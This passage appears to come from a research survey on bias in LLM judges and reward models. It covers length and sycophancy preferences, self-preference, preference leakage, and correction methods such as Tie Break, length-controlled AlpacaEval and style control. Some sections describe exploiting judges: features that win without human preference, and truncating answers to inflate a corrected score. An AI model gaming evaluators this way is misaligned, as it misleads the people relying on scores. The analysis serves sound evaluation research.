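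Across the five features, the average correlation between a feature and choices on the counterfactual pairs was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training can turn slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences. Retraining on counterfactual pairs made the models less likely to choose the version with more of each feature, which fits this explanation.

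The explanation fits length less well. The correlation between length and human preference was about the same in the training data as in the counterfactual pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter response. The reward models therefore can't simply have learned to favour long responses from the human labels in their training data. They may have learned it from something that tends to accompany length, or from the language models they were built on. The analysis also gives no direct evidence about the three LLM judges, because their developers have not published the training data.

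### Does a judge favor its own answers?

A judge that shows self-preference may choose its own answer because it is better or because it is familiar. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that asking a model whether its text beats another model's can't separate these two causes, since a strong model's text is often better.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same pairs helps account for the possibility that the judge's own answers are good. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison and found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did. But the gap could still reflect GPT-4's general taste. GPT-4 might like detailed answers whoever writes them, and also write detailed answers itself. To show that a judge prefers its own work, a researcher has to compare how it treats its own answers with how it treats other models'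 answers of the same quality.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to do this for 20 models without human votes. Each model answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same question counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

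A model that chooses at random would look unbiased on such pairs, so Yang and colleagues first tested each model on 100 pairs with a quality gap of at least 2.5 points. They kept only the models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer over one of equal quality, and subtracted a baseline computed from comparisons between other models' answers. The baseline is meant to remove the effects of position and general taste.

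Capability was often unrelated to self-preference, and in some cases more capable models showed a stronger self-preference. Several leading models could tell good answers from bad ones but still favored their own. Yang and colleagues call these models "Machiavellian Judges". The name implies intent, which their experiment did not test.

The result depends on whether the paired answers were equal in quality. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by perceived quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs. These were mostly hard cases with nearly equal scores, so the agreement is fairly good. But GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference allowed between "equal" answers.

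Such errors could produce part of the pattern. Suppose a strong model's answers usually deserve a 9 and a weak model's an 8, and one answer from each receives 8.5. The strong model's answer has probably scored too low and the weak model's too high. The strong model may then choose its own answer because it is better, which would look like self-preference. A baseline built from other models' answers would not necessarily remove the effect. Human votes on the pairs where a model chose its own answer would show how much of the preference people share.

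### Judges related to the model they grade

A judge can also favor answers by another model trained on its outputs. Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a smaller one, known as the student, and then to judge the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use that term for the resulting inflation of the student's score. They distinguish three ways the judge may be related to the model that wrote the examples. The two may be the same model, one may have been trained from the other or on its outputs, or both may belong to one family, such as different versions of GPT.

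Their main experiment used the same model to write the training answers and to judge the models trained on them. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have included another model's outputs. The three large models then compared the students' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

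The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. For students A and B, let W(A, a) be A's win rate when its teacher a is the judge, and W(A, b) its win rate when B's teacher b is the judge. A's relative gain is

gain(A) = [W(A, a) − M(A)] / M(A), where M(A) = [W(A, a) + W(A, b)] / 2

The score is the average of gain(A) and gain(B). If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, M is 50% for both and the score is 20%. If both judges prefer A by the same margin, the score is zero, so a quality difference that both find does not count as leakage.

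| Teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Both pairings with large scores include Gemini. The pairing of GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 showed almost no leakage, although each model judged its own student. Perhaps these two models write and judge alike, so each also favors the other's student. Replacing a related judge with one from another developer may therefore not remove the problem, and two judges may agree because they have the same preferences.

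Other results suggest that students pick up surface features. The smallest models tested, with one to three billion parameters, had the highest leakage scores. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly what recurs throughout the examples, such as format. Leakage also grew with the share of training data that came from the judge and was strongest on subjective questions. The judges had trouble recognizing their students' work, so they may have been responding to a familiar style without identifying its source.

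Training on a judge's answers can thus have the same effect as Judge Hack without anyone listing the features the judge rewards. But the leakage score alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. If Gemini prefers its student and GPT-4o disagrees, people might agree with either. The main experiment has no human verdicts, so it shows that the choice of judge changes the winner, but not how far each judge departs from human preference.

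### When a win is an exploit

A win is an exploit, by the human standard, when a feature raises a response's win rate with the judge and people reading the same pairs do not prefer the response to a similar degree. The features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* show how the possible results differ:

- Length is an exploit of the reward models, which prefer the longer version while people lean towards the shorter one.
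- Sycophancy is an exploit of the LLM judges. They strongly prefer it, and people are about evenly split.
- Structure is an improvement, because people prefer it about as often as the reward models do.
- Jargon is a bias of the reward models but a poor exploit. They penalize it too little, but at 47.5% it still doesn't help a response win.

A human preference that is weaker than the judge's is less convincing evidence of bias than one in the opposite direction. Suppose people really prefer a feature 80% of the time, but a third of their votes are careless and split evenly. The observed rate will be 70%, and a judge at 80% will look biased when it isn't. Careless votes pull a rate towards 50% but not past it, so they can't explain why people preferred the shorter responses. Concluding that people have no preference also requires enough votes to rule out a preference as large as the judge's,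 and 80 queries often aren't enough.

To apply the test to Judge Hack, people would need to compare plain responses with responses guided by the top features, and also with responses guided by random features. With Gemini-1.5-Pro judging GPT-4o-mini's responses, the gap between the two win rates was 20.8 points. With 400 human verdicts on each kind of pair, the standard error of the human gap would be about 3.5 points. A human gap near 20 points would mean that people also think the features improved the responses, while a gap near zero would mean that the features won by exploiting the judge. A gap in between would mean that the judge rewards a real improvement too much. For features that concern accuracy, the people would also have to be able to check the facts.

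## Resolving inconsistent verdicts with features people value

Once researchers have estimated how much weight people and a judge give the same features, they can use the differences to correct the judge's verdicts. Calderon and colleagues tried this in their Tie Break experiment, which changes only verdicts that flip when the two answers swap positions. These are the safest verdicts to change, because even choosing between the answers at random would leave the judge's agreement with people unchanged.

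### The Tie Break procedure

The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the swap test and collect the flips. Calderon and colleagues did this for Gemini-1.5-Flash with a plain prompt, with step-by-step reasoning and with ten worked examples, and for GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt and with step-by-step reasoning.
2. Fit the regression described earlier to the judge's choices, and fit it again to people's choices. Both fits leave out the flipped pairs to be resolved, so no human vote on such a pair can influence the features that decide it.
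3. Choose four features.
4. Send the pair back to a judge and ask which response shows those features better.

The ordinary prompt asks the judge to choose the response that follows the query better, has higher quality and gives more accurate and relevant information. The prompt in the last step instead defines the four features and tells the judge to consider only those. It still warns against being influenced by order or length, and the judge must still answer A or B.

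Calderon and colleagues compared four ways to choose the features:

- **Random:** four features drawn at random.
- **The judge's:** the four with the largest weights in the judge's regression.
- **People's:** the four with the largest weights in the human regression.
- **Difference:** the four with the largest human weight minus judge weight.

Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini each resolved all five sets of flips, so each set went both to the model that had produced it and to the other one. As a further comparison, both models judged the flipped pairs with the plain prompt.

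The features people value can differ considerably from those that drive a judge's verdicts. In the published weights for legal questions, which are derived from score differences, the list for people starts with confidence, avoiding self-promotion, objectivity and authority. The list for Gemini-1.5-Flash starts with expertise, depth of knowledge, informativeness and helpfulness. A judge that considers only confidence and authority may choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one.

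### Why the difference in weights should work best

Reminding a judge of features it already weighs heavily shouldn't change its verdict much. The features people weigh most heavily are a better choice, but the judge may already weigh some of them as heavily as people do. Its verdicts were then inconsistent even with those features taken into account.

The regression makes this argument more exact. For any pair, each side's log-odds of choosing A are the sum of its weights times the feature values, so

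people's log-odds = judge's log-odds + Σ (people's weight − judge's weight) × feature value

Flipped pairs are usually close, so the judge's log-odds without position bias are near zero. People's preference then depends almost entirely on the differences in weight. The table shows an invented pair for which these log-odds are exactly zero.

| Feature | Response that shows more of it | Judge's weight | People's weight | Difference |
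|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Clarity | A | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Authority | A | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Usefulness | A | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Log-odds of choosing A | | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Expertise has the largest weight for both the judge and people, and a judge comparing the responses on expertise alone would choose B. Clarity and authority have the largest differences, and a judge comparing the responses on those two features would choose A, which people also prefer.

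However, people prefer A only slightly. Log-odds of 0.15 mean they choose it about 54% of the time, so even a perfect estimate of their weights would often give the wrong answer on a pair like this. Tie Break also uses only part of the sum. It gives the judge four features to consider but not their weights, and it leaves out features that the judge overweights, such as usefulness here, even though they should count against a response.

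### Gains by choice of features

The table shows the gain in human agreement on the flipped pairs, in percentage points, compared with leaving them unresolved.

| Flips from | Flip rate | Resolved by | Plain prompt | Random | Judge's | People's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, plain | 21.3% | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| | | GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
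| Gemini-1.5-Flash, step-by-step | 32.1% | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| | | GPT-4o-mini | 4.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, ten examples | 10.7% | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| | | GPT-4o-mini | 4.2 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 19.1% | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| | | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
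| GPT-4o-mini, step-by-step | 21.5% | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 4.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| | | GPT-4o-mini | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Calderon and colleagues rank the choices of features as random ≤ judge's ≤ people's ≤ difference. The average gains of 3.2, 4.1, 5.0 and 6.7 points follow that order, but only six of the ten rows follow it completely. The judge's own features beat people's in two rows, by 0.1 and 1.9 points, and random features beat the judge's in one. Difference-based features have the largest gain in every row except Gemini-1.5-Flash resolving its own flips from the prompt with ten examples, where they gained 4.0 points and people's features gained 5.2.

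Random features produced a gain in all ten rows. The plain prompt did too, except in the two rows where it could not, because a judge saw its own flips again with the same prompt that had produced them. In the other eight rows, the plain prompt gained 3.8 points on average and random features gained 3.3. Random features therefore seem to help mainly because the pair is judged again by another model or with another prompt.

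The plain prompt does especially well on the pairs where Gemini-1.5-Flash flipped its verdict when reasoning step by step. It raised agreement on those pairs by 6.2 points, compared with 7.8 for difference-based features, so most of the improvement came from dropping the reasoning. A 6.2-point gain on 32.1% of pairs would raise overall agreement from 62.7% to 64.7%, close to the 64.6% that Gemini-1.5-Flash reached when it used the plain prompt from the start.

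The plain prompt is thus a stricter baseline than leaving flips unresolved. Difference-based features beat it in all eight rows where a gain was possible, by 3.1 points on average.

### What the gains mean for overall agreement

An unresolved flip counts as half right, so the flipped pairs start at 50% agreement. A gain of 5.2 points takes them to 55.2%. If the judge reached a verdict on all of them, it was right about 55% of the time.

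Some pairs may have flipped again under the new prompt and counted as half right a second time. If so, the judge did somewhat better on the others. For example, if 40% flipped again, the judge would have been right on 50 + 5.2 / 0.6, or about 58.7%, of the rest.

The effect on all pairs is the gain multiplied by the flip rate. For Gemini-1.5-Flash with the plain prompt, this is 0.213 × 5.2, or about 1.1 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for all five sets, using difference-based features.

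| Judge and prompt | Agreement before | Rise when Gemini-1.5-Flash resolves the flips | Rise when GPT-4o-mini resolves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, plain | 64.6% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, step-by-step | 62.7% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, ten examples | 66.0% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 63.1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step-by-step | 62.9% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Calderon and colleagues report gains of up to 10%. That figure refers to the 10.8-point gain in the set with the fewest flips, which raises overall agreement there by only 1.2 points. The judge with the lowest initial agreement had the largest overall rise, 2.5 points, to reach 65.2%.

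If Gemini-1.5-Flash agreed with people on 64.6% of all pairs and on half of the 21.3% that flipped, it must have agreed with them on about 68.6% of the pairs with stable verdicts. Matching that rate on the flipped pairs would have gained 18.6 points there, and Tie Break achieved a little over a quarter of that gain. People probably disagree with each other more about the flipped pairs, so perhaps no method could gain the full 18.6 points.

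Calderon and colleagues did not compare Tie Break with the simpler method of averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, so it is unclear whether Tie Break works better.

### Which gaps exceed chance

Calderon and colleagues do not report the number of flipped pairs or significance tests for these gains. If the flip rates refer to all 3,200 pairs used to fit and test the regression, the five sets had the following approximate sizes. The standard errors assume that every pair received a verdict, and repeated flips would make them smaller.

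| Judge and prompt | Flipped pairs | Standard error of a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, plain | 682 | 1.9 points |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, step-by-step | 1,027 | 1.6 points |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, ten examples | 342 | 2.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 611 | 2.0 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, step-by-step | 688 | 1.9 points |

Nine of the ten gains from difference-based features are more than two standard errors above zero, the exception being the 4.0-point gain on the smallest set. Tie Break with these features therefore almost certainly does better than leaving the flips unresolved.

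Gaps between two choices of features are harder to establish, because both gains are uncertain. If the two choices produced unrelated verdicts, the standard error of the gap would be 2.2 to 3.8 points, depending on the set. They probably agreed often, which would make it smaller. If they disagreed on only a quarter of the pairs, it would be 1.6 to 2.7 points. Even then, the difference-based features would beat random ones by two standard errors in only four of the ten rows, and they would not beat people's features by that much in any row. The 1.6-point gap between the plain prompt and difference-based features on Gemini-1.5-Flash's step-by-step flips is about one standard error at most.

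Averaged over the five sets, difference-based features beat random ones by 3.0 points when Gemini-1.5-Flash resolved the flips and by 3.9 when GPT-4o-mini did. The standard error would be about 1.3 points if the verdicts were unrelated and the sets had no pairs in common. Difference-based features beat people's features by only 1.1 and 2.2 points. The sets certainly share some pairs, which makes all these averages less certain. The advantage over random features is probably real, but the advantage over people's features could be chance, even though the derivation predicts it.

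A single random draw of features could also have been unusually good or bad. Repeating the experiment with many draws would show how much the random baseline varies.

### Recording a tie or asking a second judge

The simplest alternative is to leave the flip as a tie. Whether this is better than a verdict that is right 55.2% of the time depends on how bad a wrong verdict is. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 more than a tie and a wrong one is worth c less. Resolving the pair is then better on average only if 0.552 is greater than 0.448c, so c must be below about 1.23. On a leaderboard that counts a tie as half a win, c is 1, so resolving the pair is slightly better. Someone choosing between two versions of a medical chatbot might consider a wrong verdict twice as bad as a right one is good, in which case a tie is better.

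*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* compared GPT-4.1, a judge that rarely declared ties, with a method that scores responses by nuggets, the individual facts a good answer should contain. The study showed each pair to GPT-4.1 once, in random order, so it could not detect verdicts that would flip with the order, and these could be counted as ordinary wins. When people had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 chose the same one 2,298 times and the opposite one 1,102 times, compared with 1,862 and 817 for the nugget method. That is 436 more right verdicts and 285 more wrong ones, so about 60% of GPT-4.1's additional verdicts were right. By the same reasoning as before, they were worth having only if a wrong verdict does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

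Another option is to ask a second judge. The Tie Break results include this case, because each model also resolved the other's flips. The table shows the gains averaged over the five sets.

| Who resolves the flips | Plain prompt | Difference-based features |
|---|---|---|
| The judge that flipped | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| The other judge | 4.1 | 7.8 |

The second judge and the difference-based features each helped, and using both helped most. The second judge is much easier to add because it requires no feature labels, regression or human votes, and with the plain prompt it achieved about half the gain of the combination. It should probably come from a different developer, as it did here, since related models may have the same biases.

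### Escalating to a person

A person can settle pairs that the judges can't. Sending every flip to a person would cost a lot in a large evaluation, and it would miss pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong. A measure of the judge's confidence can also find some of these pairs.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to decide when to trust a judge. A cheap model judges each pair of responses first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The method doesn't include human review, but these undecided pairs are the natural ones to send to people.

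The confidence measure imitates a panel of raters. The method shows the judge a few examples of one person's past preferences before it compares the responses, then repeats the comparison with examples from other people, usually five people in all. It averages the probabilities from these runs and uses the probability of the more likely winner as the confidence. This matches human agreement better than the judge's ordinary probability for its own verdict. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, the average gap between confidence and actual human agreement was about 22 percentage points with the ordinary probability and 9.5 with the simulated panel.

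Jung and colleagues then use a set of pairs with human labels to find the lowest confidence at which they can trust a verdict. Suppose the user wants at least 85% agreement with people, so at most 15% of the accepted verdicts may be wrong. At a high threshold, the judge might accept 200 of the labelled pairs and disagree with people on 20 of them. The observed error rate is 10%, and an exact binomial calculation gives a 90% upper confidence bound of about 13%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, it might accept 300 pairs and get 39 wrong. The observed rate is 13%, but the upper bound is almost 16%, so this threshold fails. The procedure starts at the highest threshold, lowers it step by step, and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds 15%. With probability at least 90%, agreement on the accepted pairs will then meet the target.

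They tested the method on the Chatbot Arena pairs that Li and colleagues had sampled, and used 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which are all old models now. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target of 85% agreement with people in 91.0% of runs and gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs. When GPT-4-turbo had to judge every pair, it agreed with people on about 78% of them. Accepting its verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in only 0.1% of runs. Choosing the threshold by the observed error rate, without the upper bound, met the target in 54.4% of runs.

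At that coverage, an evaluation of 10,000 pairs would leave 3,680 for people to judge. A target of 80% would leave about 2,240. Jung and colleagues also tested the method on responses from models that did not appear in the labelled pairs, and it met its targets in more than 90% of runs. They did not report a similar test for a new subject, where people's preferences might differ more.

People find many of the remaining pairs hard too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes per pair. On average, the majority received 90.2% of the votes on pairs their method judged and 81.5% on pairs it declined. Random votes would average 69% to 75%, depending on the number of voters, so agreement on the declined pairs was not far above chance. One person's vote on such a pair is weak evidence, so an evaluator who refers the pair to people should collect several votes or accept that it may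 be a tie.

Even one person's vote could raise agreement more than Tie Break does, though. Suppose Gemini-1.5-Flash flips on 21.3% of pairs and a person's choice matches the human label on 70% of those pairs. Overall agreement would rise by 0.213 × 20, or 4.3 points, compared with 1.1 for Tie Break.

Whether it is better to have a person read the flips or to use Tie Break depends on the size of the evaluation. With 3,200 pairs, a person would have to read about 680 flips, which is less work than collecting the thousands of human preferences that Tie Break needs to estimate people's weights. With a million pairs, a person would have to read 213,000 flips, while Tie Break could reuse the same weights for all of them, with two more judge calls per flip.

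Most of a judge's disagreement with people comes from stable verdicts rather than flips. Gemini-1.5-Flash disagreed with people on 35.4% of pairs, counting each flip as half a disagreement, and stable verdicts accounted for 24.7 of those points. A confidence threshold can send some of these pairs to people, but a judge may also be confident in a verdict that people reject. The guarantee from Jung and colleagues limits how often accepted verdicts disagree with people, but not which responses those errors favor. A judge could meet an 85% agreement target even if all its remaining errors favored the longer response.

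## Removing a feature's influence from judge scores

Researchers who know that a judge rewards length can correct its scores afterwards without changing the judge. They need only the scores and a measurement of the feature, so the method works on closed models and on verdicts collected long ago. Unlike Tie Break, it can also change stable verdicts.

### The win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers randomized the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people had also tended to prefer longer answers in the data the designers examined. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that a model could score much higher by giving longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were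 as long as the baseline's.

They described the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression. The log-odds that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x are

(θ(m) − θ(b)) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x)

The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight of length for this model. Because tanh levels off at −1 and +1, extra words add very little once one answer is much longer than the other. The third term accounts for how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, which may be much better at coding than at other tasks, for example. This difficulty is γ(x), and ψ measures how strongly it affects each model.

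Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by dropping the second term, computing the probability of a win on each instruction and averaging the results. For example, a model might have a strength difference of −0.4 and φ = 0.8. If we ignore the third term and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 and the log-odds are 0.21, so the model wins 55% of the time. At equal length, the log-odds are −0.4 and it wins 40% of the time.

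As a test, they asked models to answer as usual, as concisely as possible, or with as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates in percent for four of the models, before → after the control.

| Model | Concise | Usual | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
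| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

A single sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points before the control and by 10 points after it. The control removed nearly all of the effect for Mixtral but, measured in log-odds, less than half of it for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4. Some of the remaining difference in scores may be deserved, since a model trying to be as brief as possible will sometimes leave out something useful.

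Controlling for length also brought the ranking of models closer to the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A judge can also rank models well while often disagreeing with people about individual pairs of answers. The older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models tuned on preference data fell, which fits the suspicion that they had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

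A developer can exploit the correction itself to inflate a model's score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with 3.7% before correction. Penalizing large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's weakness before their length, reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. The score was still inflated, though anyone who read the answers would notice the truncation.

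### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to the human votes on Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard already used a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives every model a strength and treats the difference between two strengths as the log-odds of a win. LMSYS added to this regression the differences between the two answers in length and in numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the sum of the two values, because 20 extra words matter more in an answer of 40 words than in one of 520.

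Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Controlling for these four features lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS corrected its ranking, which is based on human votes, to separate style from substance. The corrected ranking estimates which models people would choose if the answers were similar in style. AlpacaEval's correction has a different purpose, which is to bring an LLM judge's scores closer to human preferences.

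Style control has since become standard on the text leaderboard. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists it as the default view for October 28, 2026. The operators, now called Arena, also use the regression to correct biases unrelated to style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias, so that the coefficients of these features absorb them.

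The coefficients may not carry over to other kinds of queries. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary regression the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes there differently than in chat.

### Subtracting the expected score at each length

The regressions above need to know which model wrote each answer, and AlpacaEval's also needs many models to have answered the same instructions. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, need only a collection of scored responses and their lengths. They assume that a reward model's score is the sum of a true score and a bonus that depends on length alone:

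score = true score + bonus(length)

The correction also assumes that, over a large mixed collection, true quality is unrelated to length. Any trend in the average score as length increases must then come from the judge's length bonus, so subtracting the trend leaves the true score, up to a constant.

The simplest estimate of the trend is the average score of responses of similar length. Huang and colleagues got better results from local regression. To estimate the expected score of a 1,000-character response, the method takes the responses closest to that length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and fits a straight line through them. It then repeats the fit with less weight on responses that lie far from the line, so that a few odd scores can't distort it. Doing this at every length produces a smooth curve, which can rise steeply for short responses and flatten for long ones.

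The table applies the correction to three invented responses to one query.

| Response | Length in characters | Score | Expected score at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 1,600 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

C has the highest raw score, but it beats the average response of its length by the smallest margin, so the correction moves it to last place. B was 0.2 behind C and is now 0.2 ahead. If score differences are log-odds, the predicted probability that C is preferred to B falls from 55% to 45%.

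A common alternative subtracts a fixed amount per character, usually 0.001, regardless of the scale of the scores. One of the reward models, Eurus-RM-7b, gives scores in the hundreds, so deducting a point per thousand characters had no effect on its ranking. The curve adapts to each model's scale because it comes from that model's own scores.

On RewardBench, local regression raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 2.93 points on average, and no model lost more than about 1 point. Part of the gain comes from the benchmark, because the shorter response is the correct choice in 60% of its pairs. On this benchmark, the correction worked best when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated trend, which makes a judge prefer short responses. Training a Llama-3 model on one reward model's corrected scores instead of the original ones also raised its length-controlled win rate from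 41.8% to 51.4% and made its answers shorter.

The same correction can be applied to any feature that a program can count, not just length. When Huang and colleagues corrected for the number of headers, lists and bold passages, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.86 points on average.

They also corrected GPT-4's pairwise judgments on AlpacaEval. They converted the probability GPT-4 gives for each comparison to log-odds and regressed the log-odds on the difference in length between the two answers. The table shows the rank correlation between GPT-4's ranking of models and three versions of the Arena ranking from 2024.

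| Arena ranking | GPT-4, uncorrected | Dubois and colleagues' control | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.927 | 0.975 | 0.974 |
| August | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| August, with length controlled | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.965 |

Local regression did almost as well as the method designed for AlpacaEval. But on the August votes, which cover more models, neither correction improved the match with plain human preference by as much as 0.01. The large gain in the last row comes from comparing with votes that had also been corrected for length.

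### Pulling judges towards agreement

The methods described so far require someone to name the feature. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement among several judges as the signal for correcting them, so it needs neither a named feature nor human labels to train on.

Each judge compares answers by the same set of models, and an Elo system, the rating method used in chess, turns its verdicts into a rating for each model. After every comparison, a model's rating changes by

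K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison counts. In ordinary Elo, K is constant. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between, so a suspicious verdict can count for less. The network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, which shows whether the judge has picked the answer most like its own. Zhang and colleagues train the network to bring every judge's ratings close to the average rating over all judges.

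Ten models were used as both judges and contestants. The network was trained on 500 prompts and tested on 100 new ones that people had also judged. On average, the standard deviation of the judges' ratings of the same model fell from 194 to 71. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81, although each correlation was computed from only ten models.

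The plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.89, so averaging is the better choice for anyone who can run all ten judges. UDA is more useful for someone who has trained the network once and wants to run only one of those judges on new prompts.

Agreement is a risky target because judges can share a bias. If three judges gave length weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 while people gave it 0.1, moving each judge to the average would put them all at 0.4, where they would agree but still overweight length by 0.3. Adding a fourth judge with the human weight of 0.1 would lower the average to 0.325, but the correction would then make that judge, the only unbiased one, worse. Li and colleagues found high correlations between the feature weights of different language models, so shared biases are likely.

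Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. To support their approach, they prove that in a simplified model, moving every judge towards the average never increases the total absolute bias. But if all the judges are biased in the same direction, the total stays the same and the biases are only spread more evenly.

Their own experiment shows that closer agreement between judges does not always mean better scores. When they removed the information about the judge's own answer, the standard deviation between judges fell even further, to 66, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, well below its level before any correction.

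### When the correction removes real quality

Subtracting the length trend is justified only if the trend is bias. Suppose a judge ignores length and gives one point for each correct and useful fact, and that 150-word answers contain three such facts on average while 300-word answers contain six. The expected scores at these lengths are 3 and 6, so subtracting them gives a typical answer of either length a score of zero. The correction has removed a difference that readers would care about, even though the judge had no length bias.

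The regressions have the same weakness. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. A regression on votes can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the extra words, and its length coefficient includes at least part of both.

Human votes suggest that this happens in practice. The positive weight for length on Chatbot Arena means that longer answers tend to win there. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues took queries from Chatbot Arena and had a model artificially lengthen the answers, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. The comparison is rough because the voters were different, but it fits the idea that people choose long answers for their content and would rather do without the padding.

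How much to subtract also depends on the standard the scores should match. If a judge gives length a weight of 0.5 and people give it 0.2, matching human preference means removing 0.3. Removing all 0.5 leaves length with less weight than people give it, but this can still bring the scores closer to human preference if people's weight is closer to zero than to the judge's. This may be why AlpacaEval's ranking moved closer to the Arena's when Dubois and colleagues removed length's influence completely, even though Arena voters tend to choose longer answers.

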